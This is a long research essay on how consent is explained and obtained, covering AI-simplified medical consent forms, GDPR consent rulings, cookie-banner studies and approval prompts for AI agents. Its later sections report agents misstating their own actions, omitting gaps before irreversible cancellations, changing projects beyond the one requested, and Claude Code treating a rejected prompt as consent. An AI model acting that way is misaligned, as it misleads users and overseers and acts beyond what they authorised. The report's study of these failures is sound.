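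Fatima Mirza, another co-author, led a related study in the journal *NEJM AI*. Medicine@Brown's *talk me* (2024) reports that her team gave consent forms to ChatGPT with almost the same instruction.

### What a reading grade measures

Most of these studies use the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to understand a text:

```
grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59
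```

The median reading grade of Ali and colleagues' forms fell from 13.9, the level of a first-year university student, to 8.9, which would still be too hard for many patients. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Using ChatGPT to Facilitate Truly Informed Medical Consent* (2024), a summary of a talk by Mirza, cites an estimate that 54% of Americans read below the sixth-grade level.

The formula uses only the length of sentences and words. Suppose that a form for leg surgery could contain either of these sentences:

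- "Your leg may be sore after the operation, and you could lose the use of it."
- "Your leg may be sore after the operation, and you should rest it for a week."

Each sentence has 16 words and 20 syllables, so each gets the same grade:

```
0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × (20 / 16) − 15.59 = 5.4
```

A fifth-grader could read either sentence, but the second omits the risk that might lead a patient to refuse. Omitting a risk can even improve a form's readability grade, because the names of complications are often long.

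The formula also treats "stent" as no harder than "bed", since both have one syllable. Ali and colleagues therefore also measured how rare the words were. Other formulas give different grade levels for the same text. In Decker and colleagues' study, one formula put ChatGPT's text on gallbladder removal at grade 11.4 and another put it at 15.9.

Readers don't always agree with readability formulas. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, reviewed 33 studies, including one by Trapp and colleagues in which several models answered questions about radiotherapy. GPT-4's answers scored as the hardest to read, at the level of a university graduate, but 94% of patients found them easy to understand.

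Language models can usually lower the reading grade level of an existing document. In all but one of the studies of consent documents that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, the grade level fell by 10% to 47%. In the exception, a study of leaflets about pain medication, GPT-3.5's versions were harder to read than the originals and more positive in tone, which could make a risk seem smaller.

A good readability score is a poor basis for choosing between prompts, because readability formulas don't measure whether a rewritten consent form kept every risk. In *Simplifying healthcare communication* (2025), Briva-Iglesias and Peñuelas Gil tested two prompts on 100 cancer consent forms and evaluated the results with these formulas. The simpler prompt gave more readable results.

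### What simplification removes or adds

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, looked for this kind of loss. They took liver surgery consent forms from seven Korean hospitals and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them for a first-year middle school student while keeping all essential information. Liver surgeons then scored the original and rewritten forms without knowing which was which.

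The new forms used shorter sentences and easier words, but the average score for risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92 on a scale adapted from Decker and colleagues. This drop was not statistically significant in a simple comparison (P = .06), but it was after the researchers accounted for differences between hospitals and reviewers (P = .01). Scores for benefits and alternatives did not change reliably.

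Results varied widely between hospitals, which the average doesn't show. One form's risk score fell from 2.85 to 1.80, while another's rose from 1.85 to 2.15. A hospital therefore can't assume its rewritten form is sound just because a model did well on others.

In the form with the largest drop, GPT-4o mostly kept the list of complications but often cut details about their severity, consequences and treatment. For example, a patient might still read that surgery can cause liver failure but not learn when this is likely or what would follow, so she wouldn't know how much weight to give the risk.

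Some of the lower scores may reflect professional taste. The reviewers found the new forms overly simple and less professional, but did not report outright omissions. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, a 2025 review, also reports that board-certified professionals tended to judge such material more critically than people without medical training. Patients need to know whether a complication could kill them, though they may not miss a detail about how doctors manage it.

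Models can also make a form more complete. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models* (2026), Luo, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrite 33 Chinese consent forms for student counselling. Their prompt asked the models to both preserve and add key information. Experts gave the original forms an average score of 45.3 out of 100, GPT-5's versions 52.5 and Grok-4's 55.5.

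Those scores depended on whether a form covered 20 topics, such as complaints and crisis procedures, and on how specific it was. A model could raise the score by adding a sensible complaints procedure that the university doesn't have. Someone who knows the counselling service would have to check the additions.

In a study of GPT-4 summaries of cancer trial consent forms, errors occurred when the model elaborated beyond the source text, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. Waters (2025) reports in *AI meets informed consent* that the researchers got more accurate summaries when GPT-4 worked in several steps than when it summarised a form directly.

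### Whether patients understand more

Few studies have tested what people learn from a model's explanation. More often, researchers ask people how well they think they understand, or ask a clinician to judge.

| Study | Model | What people received | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aydin and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3 | A chatbot to question about a heart X-ray procedure, or a physician's explanation | Comprehension of risks | Better with the chatbot (P < .001) |
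| Chung and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | A chatbot session before a vasectomy consultation, or the consultation alone | Clinicians' rating of patients' understanding | 8.8 with the chatbot, 6.7 without |
| Cancer trial summaries | GPT-4 | Summaries of consent forms | Participants' own reports | Over 80% reported better understanding |
| Seo and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | Original or simplified explanations of a treatment app | Participants' own ratings, from 0 to 4 | Rose by 0.32 and 0.25 with simplified text, by 0.04 and 0.03 with the original |
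| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 and Grok-4 | Original and rewritten counselling forms | Ratings by 10 volunteers, out of 30 | 19.0 for originals, 22.3 and 22.1 for new versions |

The first two rows come from Dababneh and colleagues' review. Both studies were randomised trials, but the reviewers had some concerns about bias, partly because patients knew whether they were using a chatbot. Aydin and colleagues' result is the best evidence in the table that a model can help patients understand risks. But their patients could ask the chatbot questions, so the result may not apply to a rewritten form.

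*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 500 people each, one on a treatment for insomnia and one on a treatment for nicotine dependence. Three psychiatrists checked the simplified texts for accuracy. The researchers asked participants no factual questions, so participants may have learned more from the simplified texts or only felt that they had. The simplified texts also had clearer paragraphs and emphasised key points, while the originals were plain text, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in results. Even after reading the simplified texts, participants rated their understanding at only about 1.6 out of 4.

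Luo and colleagues measured what they called "reading comprehension" by having volunteers rate qualities such as clarity, friendliness and professionalism. Ratings can also depend on who seems to be speaking. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a British experiment in which 59.5% of people were satisfied with a consent conversation involving AI. When the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon, satisfaction exceeded 93%.

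People's willingness to consent can't substitute for a test of comprehension. In an experiment with the privacy policy of a children's learning app, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) found that 97.3% of parents who fell short on a comprehension quiz still consented when the design did not make them review the policy.

Koliou and colleagues searched for studies up to July 2026 and found none in which a surgical consent document written or simplified by a model improved patients' comprehension. Researchers have shown that models can make forms easier to read, but not that patients understand the rewritten forms better. A rewritten form may also be incomplete or wrong, depending on the original form, the model and the prompt.

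The missing trial would not be hard to design. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 334 people a long, medium or short form and measured their comprehension. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people answered multiple-choice questions about a general text, a model's simplified version of it, or both. Some could look back at the text, while others had to rely on memory. A similar trial with consent forms could ask patients what might go wrong, how likely it is and whether it would be permanent.

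A model could help write the questions. In the study of cancer trial summaries, GPT-4's multiple-choice questions agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. The questions should come from the original form, because a quiz based on the simplified version would not cover any risk the model left out.

### What expert review catches and costs

A clinician can spot a missing complication or a wrong treatment, and a lawyer can judge whether the text meets the disclosure duties that courts have set. Neither can tell from reading the form whether patients will understand it. Experts may also disagree, and Koliou and colleagues report that agreement between reviewers was sometimes low.

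Dababneh and colleagues' review, though careful, swaps Decker and colleagues' overall scores in its results table, giving surgeons the chatbot's 2.2 and the chatbot the surgeons' 1.6. It also lists the difference as not significant, although it was. The mistakes are easy to find by comparing the two papers, but someone reading only the review would have no reason to suspect them. These errors are a reason for some caution about the review's figures in the table above.

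Reviewers would probably catch more by checking, for each risk in the original, that the new version keeps its likelihood, severity and permanence. Software can do part of this work. *InformGen* (2025) describes a system whose draft research consent forms met nearly all of 18 rules derived from FDA guidance. Rules like these can help find a missing section, but a section can be present and still wrong.

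Review takes a modest amount of time for a form that many patients will use. At the reading speed Ali and colleagues assumed, 200 words a minute, a reviewer would need almost six minutes to read a typical original and its new version once. Four reviewers reading 15 pairs would spend just under six hours in total, before any discussion or correction. Forms for particular operations need more specialised reviewers. When GPT-4 wrote five such forms, the researchers had surgeons from the relevant specialties check them.

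### A reviewed form and a fresh explanation

After experts approve a consent form, every patient reads the wording they checked. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and Koliou and colleagues point out that the answer can change when a patient repeats or rephrases a question. Clinicians can restrict a chatbot to approved sources and test it in advance, but they usually can't check an answer before the patient reads it.

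Even a low error rate can affect many patients. Dababneh and colleagues describe a study in which 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions about spinal surgery contained serious medical errors. If each patient asked ten questions and errors occurred independently at that rate, about one patient in eight would receive at least one serious error (1 − 0.987¹⁰ ≈ 0.12). Current models may do much better than the unspecified version in that study. A mistake in an approved form could reach even more people, but the hospital would only have to find and correct it once.

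An agent's approval prompt is closer to the chatbot's answer. The agent may need to explain a command nobody has run before, on files only this user has. The user wants to answer within seconds, and no clinician or lawyer will read the explanation first.

For common actions, developers could follow the example of the reviewed form by writing a fixed sentence such as "Delete {folder}, which {number} other people use". Experts could check the wording once, as they do with crypto wallet templates, and developers could test whether ordinary users understand it. Software would then fill in the details for each deletion. Reviewers can't approve those details in advance, so the prompt would be wrong if the software miscounted the people.

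Fixed wording can also omit what matters in a particular case. The generic forms that Ali and colleagues simplified could not have covered the risks specific to one patient's operation, however clear they were. A model can adapt its explanation to the patient or the folder, but it can introduce errors in doing so.

To limit those errors in medicine, Koliou and colleagues suggest having a separate, validated system estimate a patient's risk and the language model explain the estimate without changing the number or the period it covers. Their sample prompt, which they warn is untested, also requires the model to report missing information instead of inventing it. An agent could divide the work the same way. Software would count the 412 photos and check who shares them, and the model would explain the result without vaguely calling the photos "some old files".

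## Consent under European data protection law

A patient who signs a consent form for surgery agrees to an operation. The hospital also records her name, diagnosis and scans, and in the European Union a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs what it does with them. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Under the GDPR, "processing" means nearly anything an organisation can do with such data, including collecting, reading and deleting it.

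An organisation may process personal data only if it has a legal basis, and consent is one of the six listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the organisation's legitimate interests, provided the person's own interests don't outweigh them. Hospitals usually keep medical records because the law requires it, so a patient who refuses an operation typically can't make the hospital erase the record of her visit.

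An organisation that has a person's consent must still follow the GDPR's other rules. Under Article 5, it must treat people fairly, keep to the purposes it stated and use no more data than it needs for those purposes.

### What makes consent valid

| Condition | Article | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | 4(11), 7(4) | The person can refuse without suffering for it. If a service demands consent to processing it doesn't need, that counts against the organisation |
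| Specific | 4(11), 6(1)(a) | The person agrees to particular purposes |
| Informed | 4(11) | The person knows at least who is asking and what for |
| Unambiguous | 4(11) | The person makes a statement or takes a clear action; silence is not enough |
| Demonstrable | 7(1) | The organisation can prove that the person consented |
| Withdrawable | 7(3) | The person can withdraw at any time, as easily as they consented |

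Article 9 is stricter about special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. An organisation that relies on consent to process such data needs explicit consent.

When a written declaration also covers other matters, Article 7(2) of the GDPR requires the organisation to keep the request for consent distinct from those matters and to use clear and plain language. Article 12 sets a similar standard for the information that organisations must give people about processing in general. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, advised in its 2020 guidelines on consent that an average person, not only a lawyer, should be able to understand the request. Older guidelines on transparency, which the EDPB has endorsed, suggest user panels or readability tests for organisations that are unsure whether their text is clear,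 but the GDPR doesn't require organisations to measure comprehension.

The rules surrounding these conditions may soon change slightly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would move many of the rules on cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's device, into the GDPR. Sites would have to offer refusal with a single click, then wait six months before asking the same person again. The EU's member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Council would leave cookies under the existing ePrivacy Directive, with clearer exceptions to consent, and ease some duties to inform people in low-risk situations. The European Parliament had not adopted a position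 by late November, so negotiations had not begun and the conditions in the table still applied.

### Planet49: a box ticked in advance

In 2013, a German company called Planet49 ran an online lottery with two checkboxes on its entry form. To take part, entrants had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors and partners to contact them with advertising. A link led to a list of 57 companies. The second box was already ticked. Unless entrants unticked it, an analytics service would place cookies on their devices and track their browsing to choose advertisements for them. A federation of German consumer organisations sued.

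The EU Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that the second box, which was already ticked, did not produce valid consent. The website's operator can't tell whether someone who leaves the tick in place agrees with the text, hasn't read it or hasn't noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to cookies either, because consent has to relate specifically to the processing in question.

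The Court also said that the information users receive before consenting must let them easily determine the consequences, and must be comprehensible and detailed enough for them to understand how the cookies work. It must include how long the cookies operate and whether third parties can access them. This standard resembles the medical test of material information, but the Court named particular facts instead of relying entirely on a judgment about what a reasonable person would find significant.

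The judges did not decide whether consent was freely given when people had to accept advertising to enter the lottery, because the German court had not asked them.

### Orange Romania: proving that someone agreed

Orange Romania's paper contracts for mobile phone services stated that the customer had been informed of, and agreed to, the company keeping a copy of their identity document. Sales staff ticked the box for this statement before the customer signed. Customers who objected could still get a contract, but the company wanted them to refuse in writing on a separate form. In March 2018, the Romanian regulator fined the company and ordered it to destroy the copies.

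In November 2020, the Court of Justice held that the company had to prove its customers had actively agreed and received the necessary information beforehand. A signed contract does not prove this if the seller ticked the consent box. Consent is also invalid if the contract could mislead customers into thinking they can't have a phone without agreeing. Requiring customers to fill in an extra form to refuse could also unduly affect their freedom to say no. The Court repeated that customers must be able to easily determine the consequences of consenting.

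A company that relied on approval prompts for GDPR consent would face the same burden of proof. A log entry with the word "allowed" and a time, like the signature on Orange's contracts, shows that something happened but not what the user had read. The company would also need to keep the wording and options it showed the user, and the log would have to be accurate. When Claude Code treated a rejected Remote Control prompt as consent, a log based on the software's own state would have wrongly recorded that the user agreed.

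### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explaining a decision

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the judgment, asked how the company had arrived at the assessment. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

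The company gave CK some information but withheld other details, citing trade secrets. The Vienna court handling the dispute noticed that the information CK received indicated good creditworthiness, which was inconsistent with the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice what a sufficient explanation would contain.

In February 2025, the Court answered that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it might explain that a customer with one late payment instead of three would have passed.

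A company can't defeat the request merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A national rule that generally excludes access when a trade secret is at stake is incompatible with this balancing.

*Planet49* and *Orange Romania* concern what people learn before consenting. The Austrian case adds a way to catch a wrong explanation. The person affected can compare a statement such as "three late payments led to the refusal" with their own records, and an authority can compare it with the secret method. Because the explanation must describe the method "actually applied", a plausible account of some other method, like Claude's account of its own addition, would not meet the standard.

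The right to an explanation is a poor general model for approval prompts. It covers automated decisions about people, who have to ask for the explanation and usually get it after the decision. A user who approves a deletion needs the information before the files are gone. But the right could well apply to an agent that screens tenants for a landlord, and rejected applicants could then demand an explanation even though they never saw an approval prompt.

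### "Allow" settles less than it seems to

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks an agent to organise a birthday lunch. The agent searches her address book and messages and finds that her friend Paul has coeliac disease. It asks, "Send the guest list and dietary needs to the restaurant?" and she presses "Allow".

| What happens | What her "Allow" settles |
|---|---|
| The agent sends the email | She has authorised this action |
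| The agent's provider processes her own data | Perhaps nothing, since the provider may rely on its contract with her to carry out the task |
| The provider trains its models on her messages | Nothing; this is a separate purpose that needs its own legal basis |
| The provider processes Paul's data | She has not consented for him |

Under the GDPR, consent comes from the person the data is about. The user can authorise the agent to act for her and, if the provider asks properly, consent to the use of her own data, but she can't consent for the other people whose data is in her inbox. The provider needs another basis for using their data, and legitimate interests is the most likely one. Legitimate interests is not enough for information about Paul's illness, because it isn't among the exceptions that Article 9 allows for health data. The provider would need Paul's explicit consent or another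 listed exception.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it probably doesn't apply to the user herself, but the exemption doesn't extend to companies that supply the means for those activities. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, is the most detailed regulatory text on agents, but it expressly excludes domestic use and so doesn't cover the birthday lunch.

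The guide is still useful on how much data an action needs. It gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. Downloading the list would expose everyone on it, whereas asking the organiser about one name would not. Similarly, the agent could ask the restaurant for "one gluten-free meal" without mentioning Paul. Proposing this email would protect Paul's privacy better than describing the original one perfectly in a consent prompt.

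The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, describes an organisation that uses its own agent to book travel, a task an employee used to do. If the agent uses the same services and the same data, the processing is unchanged and the organisation doesn't need a new legal basis. If the agent sends data to an outside company's language model, the organisation has to tell people about the new recipient.

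An agent can also put data to new uses without any new permission. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a company's customer records and write to its marketing platform. When the agent copies data from one to the other, it uses the data in a way the customers never agreed to. The consent ledger tries to expose this kind of cumulative violation, but here the people affected are the customers, not the person looking at the screen.

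### What regulators have said about agents

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says that organisations stay responsible for what their agents do with personal data, and that ordinary users can't carry that responsibility alone because they lack the knowledge to manage agents' safeguards. The ICO also warns against stating purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do. Explicit consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for instance if the service also works properly without their sensitive data.

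The ICO's report on agentic AI gives early views and is expressly not guidance or a statement of formal expectations, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, writes in the blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that guidance should follow in spring 2027. He acknowledges that agents raise new legal questions and that transparency may fall short if nobody tells users about the particular risks of the permissions and actions they authorise. The ICO and the UK's competition regulator advise users to start with the most limited mode, connect few accounts and check whether a permission covers one task or continues.

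The Spanish guide goes further, recommending that people be able to give, change or withdraw consent while an agent's task runs through several services, and to set it separately for categories of data, kinds of processing and recipients. Lists of permitted and forbidden uses could record their preferences. This would give people precise control, but if they mostly chose "ask", as Yan's rule-writers did, finer choices might mainly produce more prompts.

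With agents, withdrawing consent is also harder than it looks on a settings page. ITPro reports that an agent's digital key may keep working for hours after someone revokes the underlying permission. The ICO also says that complex data flows make it harder to remove a person's information once they withdraw consent. If the agent has already passed the information to other services, the organisation has to know which ones.

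The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies. On 4 December 2026, it warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that an agent connected to email or direct messages gains access to data about people who probably don't know the agent exists. Several companies had planned to train their models on private message content obtained through agents or similar tools. The Commission told them that such training would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

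This protected third parties more effectively than a better prompt could have, because they would never have seen the prompt. However, the commitments concern training and don't settle whether an agent may read a friend's message to complete a task for the user. The Commission is still assessing other problems with agents.

The EDPB has addressed agents less directly. In April 2025, it published an expert's report on the privacy risks of language models, with a travel and scheduling assistant among its examples, but the report doesn't represent the Board's position. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, concern the collection of training data from websites. Scraping raises a similar difficulty because it also involves the data of people who don't know about it. The EDPB accepts that an organisation might not have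 to notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A provider of agents might make the same argument about the thousands of people named in a mailbox, though it would be less convincing for anyone the agent is about to email anyway.

At their November 2026 meeting in Brussels, data protection authorities from around the world adopted a resolution on agents that stresses existing legal duties and human oversight (LSDI, *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*). The EU's AI Act seems unlikely to fill the remaining gap. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act doesn't adequately deal with agents that carry personal data between different parts of someone's life. For example, if Paul tells a friend about his illness and an agent passes that information to a restaurant or the friend's employer, the agent breaks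 the expectations under which he shared it.

### What cookie banners do to choices

Cookie banners are the largest test so far of on-screen consent. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the banner on a German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. The banner's position affected how many people responded to it, and highlighting the "accept" option changed what they chose. More people accepted tracking when they had a yes or no choice than when they had to select categories or companies one by one. The researchers estimated that if sites left every option off by default and asked about each purpose, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow third-party cookies.

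Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent screens on 680 popular UK websites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal set of legal requirements. They then showed different designs to 40 people as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and adding more detailed choices to that page reduced it by 8 to 20 points.

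Both studies recorded clicks, so they can't show what people understood. But people's answers changed with the design of the buttons while the websites' use of data stayed the same, so many of those answers can't have been based on careful thought about the consequences. An approval prompt for an agent could be just as sensitive to layout. If "Allow" is a bright button and "Deny" is a grey link, the share of users who approve is a poor measure of the explanation's quality.

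Making cookies as easy to refuse as to accept helps, but people still have to decide again on each site. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw while browsing. When all options were equally easy to reach, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Many dismissed the banner without choosing, and a survey found that people were often confused about what that did. The researchers estimated that letting people choose once for their whole browser would benefit them much more than improving each site's banner, because it would save so much time. A single choice suits cookies better than AI agents, because most sites' cookie requests are roughly the same, while an agent's next action may have little in common with its last.

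A refusal also has to take effect. ITPro reports that 56% of websites in Europe kept tracking people who had rejected cookies, up from 52% before a change to Google's analytics software in June 2026. The article doesn't name the study that produced these figures, and the executive it quotes about them runs Privado, which sells privacy compliance software, so the figures need independent confirmation. Comparing the recorded choice with what the software did next would show whether a refusal took effect, but few users could make this check themselves.

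### Showing people a privacy risk as a number

A prompt about personal data often has to describe a risk instead of a definite loss. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, studied how to present the risk that someone could identify who wrote an anonymous post. A language model estimates how many people share the details the writer has revealed. Each detail looks harmless by itself, but together they shrink the group of people who could have written the post. About 170 million people in the US are women, and about 11 million of them play tennis. Adding a woman's age, her state and the court where she plays would narrow the group much further.

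The researchers drew unfinished comic strips in which a character receives such an estimate before posting on Reddit, a discussion site. They used five designs and four situations, such as a threat from someone the character knows. Each of 44 Reddit users completed three strips, producing 132 stories. In 74% of the outcomes they described, the estimate made the character more aware of the risk. Most characters edited their posts moderately and kept the point, and in 79 stories (60%) the character escaped identification.

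These are predictions about fictional people, and nobody in the study had a real post to lose. Participants may also have imagined the characters as more patient than they themselves would be. The complications they imagined are more informative than the success rate. Some characters became anxious or censored themselves unnecessarily, and others couldn't tell what the number meant or what to do about it.

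Krsek and colleagues therefore recommend that a risk estimate come with a way to reduce the risk while still getting the message across. They also recommend explaining how the software calculated the estimate and how an attacker could use the details, with plain words and pictures and a tone that doesn't frighten people into silence. For the birthday lunch, "Privacy risk: medium" would meet almost none of these recommendations. "The restaurant will learn that Paul has coeliac disease. You can order one gluten-free meal without naming him" gives the consequence and a way to avoid it.

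Finer privacy settings can also increase the disclosure they are meant to limit. Krsek and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with such settings disclosed more because they took greater control to mean lower risk.

### Is privacy consent mostly a fiction?

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, thinks that improving these screens can't fix privacy consent. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he argues that it is fictional most of the time. US companies often treat people as consenting if they keep using a service after a privacy notice is posted, which is hardly evidence of agreement. The GDPR requires an affirmative action, but people still get requests from far more organisations than they could study. They also can't foresee how a company will combine their data, and a clearer form couldn't fully tell them what algorithms will do with it, because even experts can't fully predict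 that.

Solove proposes keeping consent but having the law treat it as "murky", somewhere between agreement and no agreement, so that a click gives a company only a weak and limited licence. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks. Under the duty about expectations, Robb's "Allow Always" would not have been enough to defend Muse's messages, because Meta would also have had to show that a seller would expect the permission to cover his address.

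Supporters of the GDPR can reply that its rules on fairness, purpose and data minimisation already apply even after someone gives valid consent, and that the Irish regulator stopped the planned training without asking whether users' clicks were genuine. They can also blame weak enforcement for much of the fiction of consent, since most of the banners that Nouwens and colleagues examined fell short of the law. Enforcement is a good answer to hidden "reject" buttons but a weaker one to the number of requests, because a thousand lawful banners would still be too many to read. The EDPB concedes in its guidelines on consent that people who see too many requests stop reading them.

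In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that consent works best when requests are rare, the harm is easy to imagine, and people have good reason to take the choice seriously. Cookie banners meet none of these conditions. A request to delete 412 family photos comes close to meeting them all, provided the agent hasn't already asked about fifty trivial actions that day. A request to read a mailbox is more like a cookie banner, because the user can't picture which messages the agent will combine or what it will infer from them.

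Giving consent less weight also has a drawback. Regulators and courts then decide more of what companies may do with people's data, even for people who understood the request and wanted the service. Solove warned in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that paternalistic rules can take away the choices that consent is supposed to protect. This objection is weaker for the birthday lunch, because limiting what the agent may do with Paul's diagnosis restricts the user only a little, and Paul never had a choice to lose.

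## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the eight cases, the party seeking consent also writes the explanation. A coding agent describes its own command, developers describe their own smart contract, and a company that wants personal data words the request for it. The consent ledger and some hardware wallets are exceptions, because separate software builds the explanation from records or from the request itself.

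| Case | Who writes the explanation | From what evidence | Who checks it | Did anyone measure comprehension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | The model that proposes the command | The conversation and whatever the model has read | The user, if she can read code | No |
| Consumer agents | The product's designers and the model | Often only a broad category of action | The company, after a complaint | Only through users' own ratings |
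| Consent ledger | Separate software | Recorded events and the user's restriction | The user, who can open the events | Yes |
| Crypto wallets | Contract developers, fixed rules or a model | The decoded request, sometimes a simulation | Registry reviewers or a second program | Yes, with about 20 people |
| Previews of an action | Software or a model | A supplier's text, a trial run or a prediction | Often only the user | No |
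| Medical consent | Doctors and researchers | Medical evidence and the patient's record | Ethics committees for research, courts after an injury | Yes, many times |
| Rewritten consent forms | A language model | An existing form | Clinicians, sometimes a lawyer | Rarely |
| Data protection | The organisation that wants the data | Its own plans for the data | Regulators and courts, usually afterwards | No, and the law doesn't require it |

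Researchers have measured comprehension most often in medicine, where many people misunderstand what they agreed to even after talking to a doctor. There is little reason to expect people to understand more from a prompt they read in seconds. But agents have one advantage over doctors, because software can often count exactly what a deletion will remove, while a surgeon can only give the odds of an injury.

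### What a user needs to be told

The cases point to seven things that a non-expert may need to know before answering. The evidence for them is uneven.

| The user needs to know | Support |
|---|---|
| What changes | Experimental. Wallet users answered more questions correctly when they read a plain account of the transaction |
| For whom it changes | Draft research guidance and design judgement |
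| At what cost or risk | Law on material risks, with medical experiments on how to present numbers |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Design judgement, backed by what users say they want |
| How it relates to her request | Partly experimental. The ledger study added the user's restriction and the history together |
| What is uncertain | Draft research guidance and design judgement |
| What happens after a no | Law, with medical trials of decision aids that set out the alternatives |

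None of these studies tested whether users decide differently when told if an action can be undone, though telling them seems an obvious improvement. There is some evidence that users care about reversibility. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who used a general-purpose agent seemed to want confirmation when an action was irreversible or visible to outsiders, but high stakes alone did not make them want it. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show whether irreversibility, visibility or both mattered.

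"You can undo this" is also easy to get wrong. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), that promise requires not only an undo command but also the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery method, and protection for any work done since. The action must also have no irreversible effects elsewhere. The shared folder would fail this test if the service could restore the photos but not the other three people's access to them.

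Some actions can be remedied but not undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The recipient has still read the notification, so the consent prompt should read "You can send a correction" rather than "You can undo this".

A refusal can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues contrast "you are not allowed to read my passwords file" with a ban on any action that requires the password. A prompt can make clear which of these "Deny" means by stating what the agent will do if the user refuses.

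How an agent's effects relate to the user's request matters even when everything else about them is clear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too.

Not every prompt needs a line for each of the seven items. Renaming a private file needs one line, because nobody else is affected and the user can change the name back. For a larger action, a sensible way to choose which items to include is to apply the medical test of material information to the user instead of a patient.

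### What each check can establish

A clear prompt still has to be accurate. The checks below are in rough order from weakest to strongest evidence about an action's effects, although expert review assesses something different from the others.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | What the agent reports | Whatever the agent overlooked or got wrong |
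| The supplier's description | What the tool is supposed to do in general | Undeclared side effects and the details of this case |
| Prediction | What will probably change | Hidden code, unusual data and effects the model can't see |
| Trial run | What changes on a copy | Effects on other services and changes made after the trial |
| Recorded events | What the agent has already done | Steps outside the record |
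| Expert review | Whether standard wording is correct and complete | The details of this case, and whether ordinary readers understand |
| Comparison with the outcome | Whether the explanation turned out to be right | Effects that nobody measures |

An agent's account of its actions is easy to get but unreliable. Among the user reports of failed delegation in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 (10.3%) described an agent that misstated its own actions, for example by claiming to have updated a file it hadn't changed. These are complaints, so they don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

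Agents also leave things out. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete records. In one version, where the action was reversible, 12 agents went ahead at least some of the time, and 11 of them told the user about the gap in at most half of those runs. In another version, one model often mentioned a second record that matched the user's request, but only after it had made an irreversible cancellation.

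An agent may describe the scope of the same approval differently from run to run. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) had two coding agents record which files an approval covered. In one project, Codex recorded the same 43 relevant files in all eight runs, while Claude Code recorded four different sets. Two of Claude Code's runs left out all 42 files that described the project's infrastructure. Ordinary software should therefore set the scope, because a user can't know what she has approved if the scope changes between runs.

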